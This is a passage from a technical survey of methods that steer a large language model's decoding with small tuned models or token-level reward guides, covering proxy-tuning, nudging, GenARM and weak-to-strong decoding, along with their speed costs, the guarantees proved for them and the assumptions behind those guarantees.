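Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, looked for the same pattern in what untuned models have difficulty writing. They took the first 100 tokens of good responses to more than 700 prompts and had an untuned model write nine alternative openings for each prompt. When they ranked the ten openings by the probability the untuned model assigned them, the opening of the good response typically ranked somewhere in the middle, although it tended to lead to better complete responses. The rest of a good response also became easier for the model to predict as it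 was given more of the opening, with the biggest improvement at the very start.

Their method, Weak-to-Strong Decoding, has the small tuned model write a draft. The target reads the draft in a single pass, which gives the probability $p_j$ that it would have assigned to each token. The program then looks for the first position $i$ where the geometric mean over the last six tokens reaches 0.8:

$$\left(\prod_{j=i-5}^{i} p_j\right)^{1/6} \ge 0.8$$

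At the switch, the method discards the rest of the small model's draft, and the target writes from there. Averaging over six tokens prevents a single predictable token from triggering the switch. One unlikely token can also prevent the switch. If the target gives five of the six tokens a probability of 0.95 and the sixth only 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.78 and the small model's draft continues.

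The draft model in the main experiments was Pilot-3B, which Song and colleagues made by tuning Meta's Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on responses to about 31,000 prompts. The targets were untuned models of 27 and 70 billion parameters. The switch came early on mathematics problems and later on open-ended requests. In a sample of 100 open-ended responses, 57 switched partway through a detailed answer and 33 while the draft was still analysing the question.

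The small model can therefore write much of the response. Song and colleagues found that stricter switching rules, which leave more of the text to the small model, improved scores for open-ended answers. Some of that gain may come from the small model's own writing rather than its influence on the large model. They limited drafts to 512 tokens, but whole responses had the same limit on most of their benchmarks, so the draft limit didn't force a switch there. The method also lacks the subtraction that removes a small model's knowledge gaps from the signal. If the opening contains a wrong fact, the large model has to continue from it.

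A good beginning may not always be enough. Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning only the first few tokens had limited effect, because the untuned model tended to fall into endless repetition once the steering stopped. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result. A few tokens establish little more than the tone, while Song and colleagues wait until the target model can predict the draft well, and by then the draft often shows the structure of the answer.

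### Borrowing a word where the target is uncertain

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) spreads the small model's contributions through the response. It builds on the observation that untuned models are least certain where tuning would change their output. With Llama 2 70B on arithmetic problems, when the untuned model's most probable token had a probability below 0.1, the tuned model had a different top token more than 90% of the time. The researchers counted a difference as substantial when the tuned model's top token was not among the untuned model's top three. A probability cut-off of 0.5 caught over 80% of the positions with a substantial difference, while marking only 11% of all positions.

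The procedure is simple:

1. The target writes, one token at a time, for as long as its most probable token has at least a set probability (0.3 or 0.4 in the main experiments).
2. When the probability falls below that, the small tuned model writes a short continuation.
3. If the continuation reaches the end of the response, the program adds all of it and stops.
4. Otherwise it keeps only the first word, and the target resumes.

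In the three-token example, the large model's most likely token, A, has a probability of 0.6. That is above the cut-off, so the program writes A without using the small model, even though tuning doubled the small model's probability for B. If A's probability had been below the cut-off, the program would have written B, using only the small model's prediction. Nudging therefore takes each word from one model or the other, unlike reweighting, which blends the models' predictions at every token.

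The method relies on the small and large tuned models ranking similar words highly at these points. Fei and colleagues measured how often the large tuned model's top-ranked word was among the small one's top three. Depending on the task, this happened between 65% and 83% of the time for Llama 2 and between 58% and 88% for Google's Gemma 2. For OLMo, an open model family whose smallest version has only a billion parameters, the figure was below 50%.

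In most tests, about 10% of the final tokens came from the small model. These were largely formatting and connecting words, such as "Great", "Here" or the number at the start of a list item, while the target supplied most of the facts and reasoning. The method relies on the target being uncertain where it needs help, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes well-calibrated probabilities. If an untuned target assigns high probability to the opening words of a harmful or useless answer, the small model is not used to change them.

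### Training a small model to score the next token

The remaining approach replaces the tuned and untuned pair with one model trained to steer the large model. Ordinary reward models are poorly suited to steering because they learn to score finished responses. An earlier method, ARGS, uses such a model to score unfinished text, which makes the scores unreliable. Another, Transfer-Q, takes ten candidates for the next token, writes a continuation of each and scores the results, which is slow.

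Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, give the reward model the same form as a language model. Its reward for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

They train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, by minimising the average of

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_r \log\pi_r(y_w\mid x) - \beta_r\log\pi_r(y_l\mid x)\Big)$$

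where $\beta_r$ is a training setting. This resembles the DPO loss without the reference model. Developers can therefore train the guide once and combine it with different targets. While the target writes, the program draws each token from

$$\tilde{\pi}(v\mid s) \propto \pi_L(v\mid s)\;\pi_r(v\mid s)^{1/\beta}$$

so $1/\beta$ plays the part of guidance strength. ARGS already scores tokens during writing in a similar way, but with scores from a model that never learned to judge fragments. In the tests with longer responses, Xu and colleagues had to reduce its strength from 1.5 to 0.4 to stop it from producing gibberish.

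Xu and colleagues prove that requiring rewards to be log-probabilities does not restrict what the guide can express about whole responses, because subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt turns any reward into the log-probability of some distribution. The same idea applies to a single step. The ratios in the three-token example were 0.5, 2 and 0.75, which do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total gives 0.154, 0.615 and 0.231, which form a probability distribution. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these numbers and rescaling gives 0.414, 0.276 and 0.310, as before. One suitable model could therefore replace the pair at that step.

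Training may not produce such a model. The guides began as copies of ordinary 7B language models, so they probably kept some of those models' tendencies in predicting the next word. The formula doesn't remove these tendencies, because it doesn't divide by an untuned model's probabilities.

With several guides, the program raises each guide's output to a power that sets that guide's weight, then multiplies the target's probabilities by the results. Xu and colleagues trained one guide for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then adjusted the balance between them without further training. Training a guide took 12,162 seconds in their main setup, compared with 11,722 seconds for an ordinary reward model of nearly the same size.

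### What each method needs from the target

The methods differ most in what the program must be able to get out of the target model:

| Method | Small models it runs | Same vocabulary as target? | What the target must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level reweighting | Tuned and untuned | Yes | Logits for the whole vocabulary at every token |
| Token-level reward model (GenARM) | One trained guide | Yes | Logits for the whole vocabulary at every token |
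| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | Tuned | No | Its probability for each token of a draft, then a continuation |
| Nudging | Tuned | No | The probability of its top token, and continuations of partial text |
| Chunk-level search | Tuned and untuned | No | Sampled continuations of partial text |
| Best-of-$N$ with a small pair | Tuned and untuned | No | Complete sampled responses |

Reweighting requires a shared vocabulary because the program adds numbers token by token, so entry 500 in each list has to refer to the same piece of text. The models need not come from the same family. Zephyr, a tuned version of a Mistral model, could guide Llama 2 because both use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It could not guide Llama 3 this way because Meta had changed the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues point out that even companies that keep their weights private often publish their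 tokenizers, so outsiders could in principle train a small model that uses the same vocabulary.

Chunk-level search works across different tokenizers because it passes text between models. The program converts the target's tokens to text, splits that text with the small models' tokenizer and computes the score. Fei and colleagues use the space between words as the boundary, so the small model contributes "Sure," with its comma even if its tokenizer splits that into two tokens. This let them steer Gemma 2 27B with Llama 2 7B Chat. Such a pairing is useful when a new base model has no tuned small version yet. Song and colleagues also used their Llama-based draft model with a Gemma target.

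A private model behind an API (an interface through which other programs send it prompts) is harder to steer. When Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5 in 2023, the API returned only five log-probabilities per token. It also began a new reply with every call and couldn't continue a partial one, so they couldn't steer a longer answer token by token. They tested only multiple-choice questions about recent news, reweighting the letters A to D.

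Chunk-level search needs no probabilities, but it does need an interface that can continue a partial response. Zhou and colleagues ran it on another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The interface didn't save the model's internal calculations between calls, so the model had to reprocess the prompt and all the text so far for every chunk. They therefore lengthened the chunks from 30 tokens to 100, which cuts the number of rounds for a 400-token response from 14 to 4 and gives the small models fewer chances to intervene. If an interface accepts only complete prompts and returns only complete replies, best-of-$N$ is the only method in the table that works.

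The company that runs the model thus largely decides which methods an outsider can use. Liu and colleagues urge developers to share output probabilities for this reason. But someone who has downloaded the weights can use any method that the vocabularies allow.

### Speed and computing cost

Liu and colleagues found that token-level reweighting with two 7B models slowed generation more than the added parameters alone would predict. Writing 512 tokens took 41.6 seconds with a 13B target, compared with 16.4 for a directly tuned 13B model, and 88.2 seconds with a 70B target, compared with 55.7 for a directly tuned 70B model. That is about 2.5 and 1.6 times as long, while parameter counts would predict 2.1 and 1.2. Their program ran the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran them simultaneously on three GPUs was about as fast as a tuned model on its own, so extra hardware can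 avoid the delay.

Mitchell and colleagues sped up reweighting with speculative decoding, a general technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and larger models check them all at once. The small tuned model writes a block of tokens on its own. The large and small untuned models then each process the block in a single pass, which is much faster than writing it token by token. This gives the program the reweighted probabilities at every position in the block. The program draws its own token at each position and keeps the small model's tokens up to the first disagreement, where it uses its own token instead and starts a new block. The output is the same as that of ordinary reweighting.

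This works because the small tuned model and the reweighted combination agree at most positions. With a 70B target and 7B guides, speed on conversational prompts changed as follows:

| How the text was generated | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Reweighting, one token at a time | 6.0 |
| Reweighting, blocks of 2 | 9.2 |
| Reweighting, blocks of 4 | 12.5 |
| Reweighting, blocks of 8 | 13.8 |
| Reweighting, blocks of 16 | 12.1 |
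| Tuned 70B model, one token at a time | 9.3 |
| Tuned 7B model, one token at a time | 28.0 |

Blocks longer than eight tokens don't help, presumably because the program throws away too many guesses. The steered model was faster than the tuned 70B model, but the comparison favours steering, since a tuned 70B model can use speculative decoding too. It is fairer to conclude that speculative decoding saves more time than running the two guides adds.

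GenARM needs only one guide. On a single GPU with a 7B target and a 7B guide, Xu and colleagues used it to generate 128 tokens in 7.28 seconds. ARGS took 7.74 seconds, CARDS (which repeatedly samples short segments and rejects those with low rewards) took 87.09, and Transfer-Q took 130.53. They don't give a time for the target alone, but a guide as large as the target should roughly double the computation. The relative increase would be much smaller if the same guide steered a 70B target.

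The handover methods add the least time. In a test on 20 prompts, Song and colleagues found that Weak-to-Strong Decoding took between 0.84 and 1.03 times as long per token as the untuned target alone. It can be faster because the small model writes part of the response. Fei and colleagues found that nudging Llama 2 70B with a 7B model kept 87% of the large model's normal speed, provided the program reused each model's stored calculations for the text so far.

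The direct comparison between nudging and proxy-tuning shows a much larger difference, but its setup slowed proxy-tuning especially. Nudging took 286 seconds on 100 arithmetic problems, and proxy-tuning took 5,330. Both programs called the models through an API without storing any calculations, so each of the three models that proxy-tuning uses had to process the text again for every token. When run directly on GPUs, proxy-tuning made a 70B model only about 1.5 times slower.

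Chunk-level search requires the most computation from the target. With $W$ and $K$ both set to 4, the target writes 16 tokens for every token in the final response, and both small models read all 16. The target can write the chunks in parallel, so the user may not wait 16 times as long, but the total computation is the same. Zhou and colleagues compare their search with best-of-$N$ at equal numbers of samples and don't report generation speeds. Using only four samples at a time for 70B targets reduces the computation, but the search still needs much more than adding two 7B models to each step would.

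All these figures come from research code running models released between 2023 and 2024, and none of the papers reports using its method in a deployed product. One practical obstacle is that programs for serving language models efficiently are designed for a single model to produce each response. Song and colleagues tried to build their complete method into vLLM, a popular serving program, and gave up because the code became too complex. Their procedure switches models only once per response, whereas reweighting has to coordinate three models at every token.

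## The guarantees that have been proved and what they assume

Most theorems about guided decoding start from the same ideal, the optimal distribution over whole responses with the large model as the reference. Researchers have proved how close some procedures come to this ideal, how far they can move a model from its original behaviour, and when they are certain to raise the average reward. Every proof assumes something about the reward or the guide that is only partly true of real systems. Token-level reweighting misses the ideal even when the guides are perfect.

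### The normaliser that token-level reweighting leaves out

Suppose a large model writes two-token responses. It starts with a or b, each with probability 0.5. After a, it picks c with probability 0.9 and d with probability 0.1. After b, it picks c or d with probability 0.5 each. The ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small untuned model's is 1 for every token except those after a, where it is 0.2 for c and 1.8 for d.

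| Response | Large model | Product of ratios | Large model × ratios | Sequence-level target (divided by the total, 0.68) | Token-level reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| a, d | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| b, c | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.25 |
| b, d | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.25 |

The sequence-level target starts with $a$ with probability 0.265. Token-level reweighting leaves that probability at 0.5, because both first-token ratios are 1. After $a$, the reweighted values are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for $c$ and 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 for $d$. The program divides both by their sum, the normaliser $Z(a)$ = 0.36. A normaliser this low means that the large model usually follows $a$ with a token that tuning makes less likely, which is a good reason to choose $a$ less often. But the program has already chosen $a$ by then, and dividing by $Z(a)$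 discards this information.

Let $R(y)$ be the product of the ratios along a response. The two distributions are

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_L(y\mid x)\,R(y)}{Z_{\text{seq}}(x)}, \qquad \tilde{\pi}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_L(y\mid x)\,R(y)}{\prod_t Z(s_t)}$$

The target divides every response by the same number, while token-level reweighting divides each response by the normalisers along its own path. Sampling the target exactly therefore requires multiplying each candidate token's probability by one more factor, the product of all later ratios averaged over the large model's possible continuations. Here the factor is 0.36 for a and 1 for b, which changes their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.265 and 0.735 after renormalising. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) calls this factor the "future correction" and proves that token-level reweighting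 is exact only at the last token. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* derives the equivalent correction to the logits. The factor remains hard to compute despite these results, because it depends on every possible continuation.

The forecast in the small pair's scores applies only to the small model. Ratios of 0.2 and 1.8 are possible only if the small untuned model picks c and d with probability 0.5 each after a. Its average ratio is then exactly 1, so the pair's score for a is neutral. The large model picks c far more often, which lowers the average ratio to 0.36.

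This explains why the problem vanishes when the target and the untuned guide are the same model and the guidance strength is 1. The normaliser is then

$$Z(s) = \sum_v \pi^{-}(v\mid s)\,\frac{\pi^{+}(v\mid s)}{\pi^{-}(v\mid s)} = \sum_v \pi^{+}(v\mid s) = 1$$

for any text $s$, and the procedure reproduces the tuned model exactly. That has little practical use, since a developer could simply run the tuned model. At other strengths the mismatch returns. If the small untuned model in the example were itself the target and also started with a or b equally often, a strength of 2 would square the ratios and make the normaliser after a equal to 1.64. The sequence-level target would then start with a with probability 0.621, and token-level reweighting would still give 0.5.

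In this example, token-level reweighting falls short of the ideal but still improves on the original large model. With $\log R(y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$, the average reward minus the KL penalty is −0.695 for the original model, −0.511 for token-level reweighting and −0.386 for the ideal, so reweighting achieves about 60% of the possible improvement.

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the error. The program writes many responses in parallel, weights each one by the product of the normalisers along its path, and periodically replaces low-weight responses with copies of high-weight ones. In the example, responses that start with "a" get a weight of 0.36 and the others a weight of 1, which restores the right proportions. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses this approach to sample from a single model's whole-response distribution raised to a power, which is closely related to same-model steering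 at strengths other than 1. However, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that the number of parallel responses needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the desired distribution and the one the program samples from.

It is unclear how much the correction matters in practice. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) tested a similar correction on a decoder that combines one model's predictions under several chains of reasoning. The correction mostly changed the surface form of the answers rather than task performance. This result may not apply to steering a large model with a small one, because their predictions probably differ more than one model's predictions do under different chains of reasoning.

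### What a token-level reward model can represent

Xu and colleagues state that GenARM's reward model can "provably guide frozen LLMs toward any distribution achievable by traditional RMs", where traditional RMs are reward models that score whole responses. Their theorem is about which rewards the model can represent. For any reward $r(x,y)$ and any positive $\beta_r$, there is exactly one distribution $\pi_r$ for which $\beta_r\log\pi_r(y\mid x)$ equals $r(x,y)$ up to a term that depends only on the prompt $x$.

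Subtracting the right constant for each prompt produces such a distribution. This constant exists whenever responses have a maximum length and rewards are finite. Only one distribution works, because any two that did would be constant multiples of each other, and both must add up to one.

However, the theorem is about whole responses, while GenARM's sampler rescales probabilities at every token. In the a/b example, if the reward is $\log R(y)$ and $\beta_r$ is 1, the only guide that represents this reward gives the four responses probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.25. This guide starts with a or b equally often, as the large model does. The sampler therefore again assigns probability 0.5 to a, which misses the target even though the guide represents the reward perfectly.

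A different guide would produce the right output if it assigned probability 0.265 to starting with a and 0.735 to starting with b, and kept the same later probabilities. But its log-probabilities would no longer represent the original reward, and it would suit only this large model. Xu and colleagues intend developers to reuse one guide with several large models, so the guide can't contain a different future correction for each.

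Another interpretation is based on earlier work on how people choose between responses. If people compare responses by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, the guide learns to score a token by its effect on all later rewards. Every token's score would then include a forecast of those rewards. But the forecast assumes ideal behaviour in a separate problem that rewards varied output, so it doesn't account for what the large model tends to write next.

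### Guides that prefer a worse opening

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, prove that two earlier methods can give a lower score to an opening that leads to the best response than to one that doesn't.

Controlled Decoding scores an opening by the average reward of the responses that the original model would write from it. In the proof, the best response has a reward of 6, but it shares its opening with a response whose reward is −6. The model writes each half the time, so their opening scores 0. A different opening always leads to a response with a reward of 4, so the method ranks that opening higher.

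The other method, PARGS, learns from human comparisons. When a person prefers one response to another, PARGS assumes the person also prefers its opening. Rashid and colleagues construct a dataset of three comparisons in which the best response beats a second response, which in turn beats two others that begin like the best one. The best response's opening therefore wins one comparison and loses two, and PARGS learns to score it lower than the second response's opening.

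Both proofs assume unlimited training and a model flexible enough to learn any set of scores, so more data of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem. But each proof relies on only one constructed case, and neither shows how often the problem occurs in real text.

Rashid and colleagues propose scoring a partial text by its best possible completion instead. They train the guide so that its score for any partial text equals its highest score for that text plus one more token. They think this score shouldn't depend on the original model, because that is the model they want to improve.

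This goes further than the usual objective does. With a KL penalty, the correct score for an opening is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$, averaged over the original model's completions, and it lies between the average and the maximum. Applying each rule to the Controlled Decoding example gives:

| Scoring rule | Opening that leads to 6 or −6 | Opening that leads to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (Controlled Decoding) | 0 | 4 |
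| KL-penalised optimum, $\beta = 10$ | 1.70 | 4 |
| KL-penalised optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 5.31 | 4 |
| Best completion (Rashid and colleagues) | 6 | 4 |

The KL-penalised optimum prefers the opening that leads to the best response only when $\beta$ is below about 3. A larger $\beta$ keeps the steered model closer to the original, which has a 50% chance of writing the bad response after that opening, so the safer opening is the right choice. Controlled Decoding's preference for the safer opening is therefore a mistake only if the developer wants strong steering.

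### Bounds on the reward gap and on drift

A method that uses average forecasts can miss the best response and still improve on the model it starts from. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind. Its method starts from a tuned baseline model. At each step, it multiplies the baseline's probability for each candidate token $v$ by $e^{Q(s,v)/\tau}$, where $Q(s,v)$ is the average reward if the baseline finishes the response after $v$ is added to the text so far, $s$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the method penalises departures from the baseline.

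Let $V^*$ be the highest average reward that any model could earn, with no KL penalty, and let $V$ be the average reward of the guided output. The theorem states that

$$V^*(x) - V(x) \;\le\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_{\text{ref}}\big) - \tau\,h(x)$$

Here $\rho^*$ is a distribution that achieves $V^*$, $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before tuning, and $\beta$ is the KL penalty used to tune the baseline. The term $h(x)$ adds up how far the guided model departs from the baseline at each token. It is never negative, so it can only make the bound tighter.

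The proof splits the gap into two parts. The first compares the baseline with $\rho^*$. By assumption, the baseline has the best possible trade-off between reward and KL penalty, so it does at least as well on that trade-off as $\rho^*$, and its reward falls short of $V^*$ by at most the KL penalty for $\rho^*$. The second compares the guided model with the baseline. At each token, the guided model uses the distribution with the best trade-off between $Q$ and departure from the baseline. Copying the baseline is always an option, so each step raises the expected reward by at least $\tau$ times the departure, and adding up the steps gives the second term.

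The bound is more useful when the untuned model is more likely to produce the best responses. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the untuned model answers correctly 1% of the time. The KL term is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the guided model's average reward is at least 0.54. But suppose only one exact wording earns the highest reward. If it has 200 tokens and the untuned model gives each a typical probability of 0.6, the KL term is about 102. The bound on the gap is then about 10, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the gap can't exceed 1 anyway.

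A second bound limits drift from the untuned model. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and responses have at most $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_{\text{guided}} \,\|\, \rho_{\text{ref}}\big) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{T}{\tau}\right) r_{\max}$$

Tuning can raise the log-probability of a response by at most $r_{\max}/\beta$, and guidance can raise that of each token by at most $r_{\max}/\tau$. The combined bound therefore grows with the number of tokens $T$, which makes it very loose for long text. Chakraborty and colleagues used $\tau = 1$ and allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens, so with rewards up to 1 the bound exceeds 2,000. If the model originally gave each token a typical probability of 0.6, forcing it to write one fixed response of that length would raise that response's log-probability by only about 1,050.

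*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ARGS and Controlled Decoding. Its proof assumes only that response length is limited and that token scores lie between 0 and some maximum, so the drift bound holds even if the scores are wrong. The bound doesn't transfer directly to a pair of tuned and untuned models, because the log-ratio between two models has no maximum. To get such a bound, a developer would have to cap the log-ratio.

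Chakraborty and colleagues' guarantee on reward requires much more. The baseline must be exactly optimal for the same reward that guides the decoding. In their experiments, the baselines were DPO-tuned models and the rewards came from separately trained reward models, so the baselines need not be optimal for those rewards. The theorem also uses exact averages, but the program scores only one completion for each candidate token. According to Xu and colleagues, the released code cuts that completion to 20 tokens. Finally, the baseline is a tuned version of the model being steered, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where only a small tuned model exists.

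### Removing tokens instead of reweighting them

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee for safety, where the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. It defines the value of a partial response as the probability that the response ends up safe if the original model finishes it. The method removes every candidate token that would bring this value below a threshold $c$, then samples from the remaining tokens with their relative probabilities unchanged.

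Removing next tokens whose value, the chance that the response will be safe, is below a threshold $c$ provably never makes the output less safe on average. The value of the text so far is the average of the values after each possible next token, and removing the lowest values can't reduce an average. The proof assumes that at least one token always meets the threshold. If the values are exact, this is certain when the model's initial chance of a safe response is at least $c$, but the assumption can fail on the prompts where the model is most likely to be unsafe.

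They also limit unnecessary interventions, meaning cases where the program would have changed a response that was going to be safe anyway. If the original model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the share of its safe responses that the filter disrupts is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For $p = 0.9$, a threshold of 0.5 disrupts at most 11% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.2 disrupts at most 2.8%. For a range of prompts, the bound uses the average of the second factor across them. The proof tracks the odds that a response will turn out unsafe. Among responses that end up safe, these odds stay constant on average, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that they ever rise far above their starting value.

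Both theorems assume access to the true values, which nobody has. When learned estimates are used instead, Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit on interventions by choosing the threshold on a held-out set of safe responses. They give no similar fix for the safety guarantee.

Errors in the estimated values affect filtering and reweighting differently. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true value and the program multiplies token probabilities by $e^{\lambda V}$, the errors can move up to $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the probability to the wrong tokens. With $\lambda = 10$ and errors of 0.1, that is 46%. Filtering changes only if an error moves a token's estimated value across the threshold $c$, so it is more robust than reweighting when most values are far from $c$ and can be less robust when many are close.

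### Letting the small model write the candidates

A program can also approximate the ideal distribution by sampling, and a small model can make the samples cheaper. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, have a small model $\pi_S$ write $n$ candidates for the next step of a mathematical argument. A separate reward model scores them, and the large model $\pi_B$ computes the probability of each one in a single pass. The program then picks a candidate at random in proportion to the weight

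$$w(y) = e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\,\frac{\pi_B(y\mid x)}{\pi_S(y\mid x)}$$

where $\lambda$ plays the part of $1/\beta$. The second factor corrects for the fact that the wrong model wrote the candidates. With enough candidates, the choice follows the large model's ideal distribution.

The theorem gives a sufficient number. For rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the program's is at most $\epsilon$ if

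$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\big(\chi^2(\pi_B\,\|\,\pi_S) + 1\big)\,e^{2\lambda r_{\max}} - 1}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}$$

The term $\chi^2 + 1$ is the average of $\pi_B/\pi_S$ over text that the large model writes. It equals 1 when the two models agree and becomes very large when the small model rarely writes what the large one would. The theorem also assumes coverage, meaning that $\pi_B/\pi_S$ never exceeds some finite limit, because reweighting cannot recover a step that the small model never writes.

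Geuter and colleagues used $\lambda = 20$ with rewards up to 1. At these values, guaranteeing $\epsilon = 1$ would take about $10^{17}$ candidates even if the two models were identical, while their main experiments used 16 and 64.

That number is so large mostly because the end of the proof assumes the worst case. An earlier line bounds the divergence by $\log\big(1 + (M-1)/n\big)$, where $M$ is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. If the models were identical and half of all steps earned a reward of 1 and the rest 0, $M$ would be about 2, and 16 candidates would bring the divergence below 0.07. So the procedure can work well when good steps are common and the small model writes them. The experiments are consistent with this. With 16 candidates, the full method averaged 51.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.6% when the large model wrote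 the candidates and 49.0% when the program used the small model without the correction.

The theorem covers one step at a time, and small divergences can add up over the 14 or so steps in a typical solution. Also, as in the a/b example, rescaling at each step gives the ideal distribution for whole solutions only if the step rewards already contain the right forecast.

The full method has a fallback that the theorem doesn't cover. If the chosen candidate's adjusted score is below a threshold, the large model writes $n$ new candidates and the program picks one. Geuter and colleagues state in a second theorem that the average true reward of the full method approaches that of the ideal distribution as $n$ grows. This appears to require a further assumption, that steps above and below the threshold have the same average true reward, because the second draw makes steps above the threshold more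 common. If the ideal distribution produced such steps 90% of the time, the full method's rate would approach 99%. If those steps had a higher average true reward than the rest, the full method's average would end up above the ideal distribution's, but its output still wouldn't follow that distribution.

*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) uses a small tuned model to write the draft and takes the preference signal from that model's tuning. Its algorithm recovers the large model's ideal distribution if the small model's tuning reached its optimum. According to the paper, this depends on how developers trained the small model, and a model tuned for one task may not do well on others.

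### Does strong guidance turn a model into its guide?

*LLMdoctor* includes a proof of what it calls a ceiling effect. It concerns methods that use a guide's own log-probability as the reward, so that the next token comes from

$$\tilde{\pi}(v\mid s) \propto \pi_L(v\mid s)\,\pi_g(v\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\pi_g$ is the guide and $\alpha$ the guidance strength. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the guided model always picks the token that the guide finds most probable. The paper concludes that the guide's capabilities cap the performance of the large model.

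The guide gives its most likely token a higher probability than any other token, so the ratio of another token's probability to the top token's is below 1 and approaches zero when raised to a growing power. The large model's probabilities only multiply this by a fixed factor, so the result still approaches zero, provided the large model gives the guide's top token some probability. If several tokens tie for most likely under the guide, the large model's probabilities determine the choice among them.

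The result is correct but describes only the limit. In the earlier three-token example, the large model prefers A and the small tuned model prefers B. With the small tuned model as the only guide, A is still the most likely token at strength 1, with probability 0.59, but at strength 5 B has probability 0.93. Between those strengths, the output depends on both models, and the theorem does not bound its quality. The theorem is therefore compatible with benchmark results in which guided models outperform their guides.

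In a discussion after the proof, *LLMdoctor* extends the claim to moderate guidance, arguing that the combination can't outperform a model that already optimises whatever the guide's probabilities measure. This is true of any model that is optimal by that measure, but a small guide may not be. A model can recognise good answers that it couldn't write, as Razin and colleagues found with Hamiltonian cycles. The paper also presents its training method as a way around the limit, but the proof holds however developers trained the guide, so any guide used in this formula reaches the same limit at high enough strength.

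GenARM uses exactly this formula, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem assumes that the reward is the guide's own log-probability, so it doesn't cover emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, which use the ratio of two models' probabilities. As their guidance strength grows, the output converges to the token with the highest ratio, which may be a token the tuned guide would almost never write.

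Strong guidance by the difference between two models can be worse than imitating the small tuned model. Suppose tuning raises the small model's probability for a sensible token from 0.3 to 0.6, and for a nonsense token from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The ratios are 2 and 100. Suppose also that the large model gives the sensible token a probability of 0.1 and the nonsense token one in a million. At strength 1, the reweighted values are 0.2 and 0.0001, so the sensible token is far more likely. At strength 3, the ratios are cubed and the values become 0.8 and 1, so the nonsense token is more likely. No theorem in this section guarantees that a model strongly guided in this way will be even as good as its guide.

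When the untuned guide is the target itself, the output at strength 1 equals the tuned model's. This is still imitation, but the tuned model is as large as the target, so a small model's limits don't apply. At higher strengths, the output goes beyond the tuned model's and can have the same problem with extreme ratios.

### From a given reward to human preference

All these theorems describe how well a procedure optimizes a given reward. They hold for any reward, even one that counts exclamation marks, so whether people would like the result depends on the reward. Any tuned model is optimal for its own implicit reward, so a developer can always satisfy the assumption that the guide is optimal by defining the reward as the guide's log-ratio. The guarantee then applies to that log-ratio, including any mistakes the tuning introduced.

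Geuter and colleagues treat the reward model's score as a stand-in for a "golden" reward, which represents what people really want. But their theorem about the golden reward compares the method's output with the distribution that is ideal for the stand-in. If that distribution scores badly on the golden reward, output that approaches it will score badly too. Einbinder and colleagues' guarantee likewise concerns responses that are safe according to the chosen safety measure.

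A theorem connecting a stand-in reward with human preference would need a limit on the reward's errors in the text that steering produces. Measuring errors on the large model's ordinary responses gives only a weak limit. In best-of-$N$ sampling, for example, no response can become more than $N$ times as likely as it was in a single sample, so the average error can grow by at most a factor of $N$. If a reward between 0 and 1 is wrong by 0.05 on average on ordinary responses, its average error after best-of-16 selection could be as high as 0.8. Token-level reweighting has no such fixed factor, because the ratio between two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily large.

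## Experiments where the true reward is known

The theorems don't establish whether a small pair's log-ratio still tracks the intended reward when a larger model writes the text. This is hard to test with human raters, because a poor result could come from the small pair's guidance or from inconsistent ratings. Some researchers therefore replace the raters with a scoring function, called the *gold reward*, and treat its scores as the truth.

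### A scoring function in place of people

The experiment has four steps:

1. The gold reward scores pairs of responses, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into artificial preferences.
2. A small model learns from these preferences.
3. The small model's tuned and untuned versions steer a larger model that has never seen the preferences.
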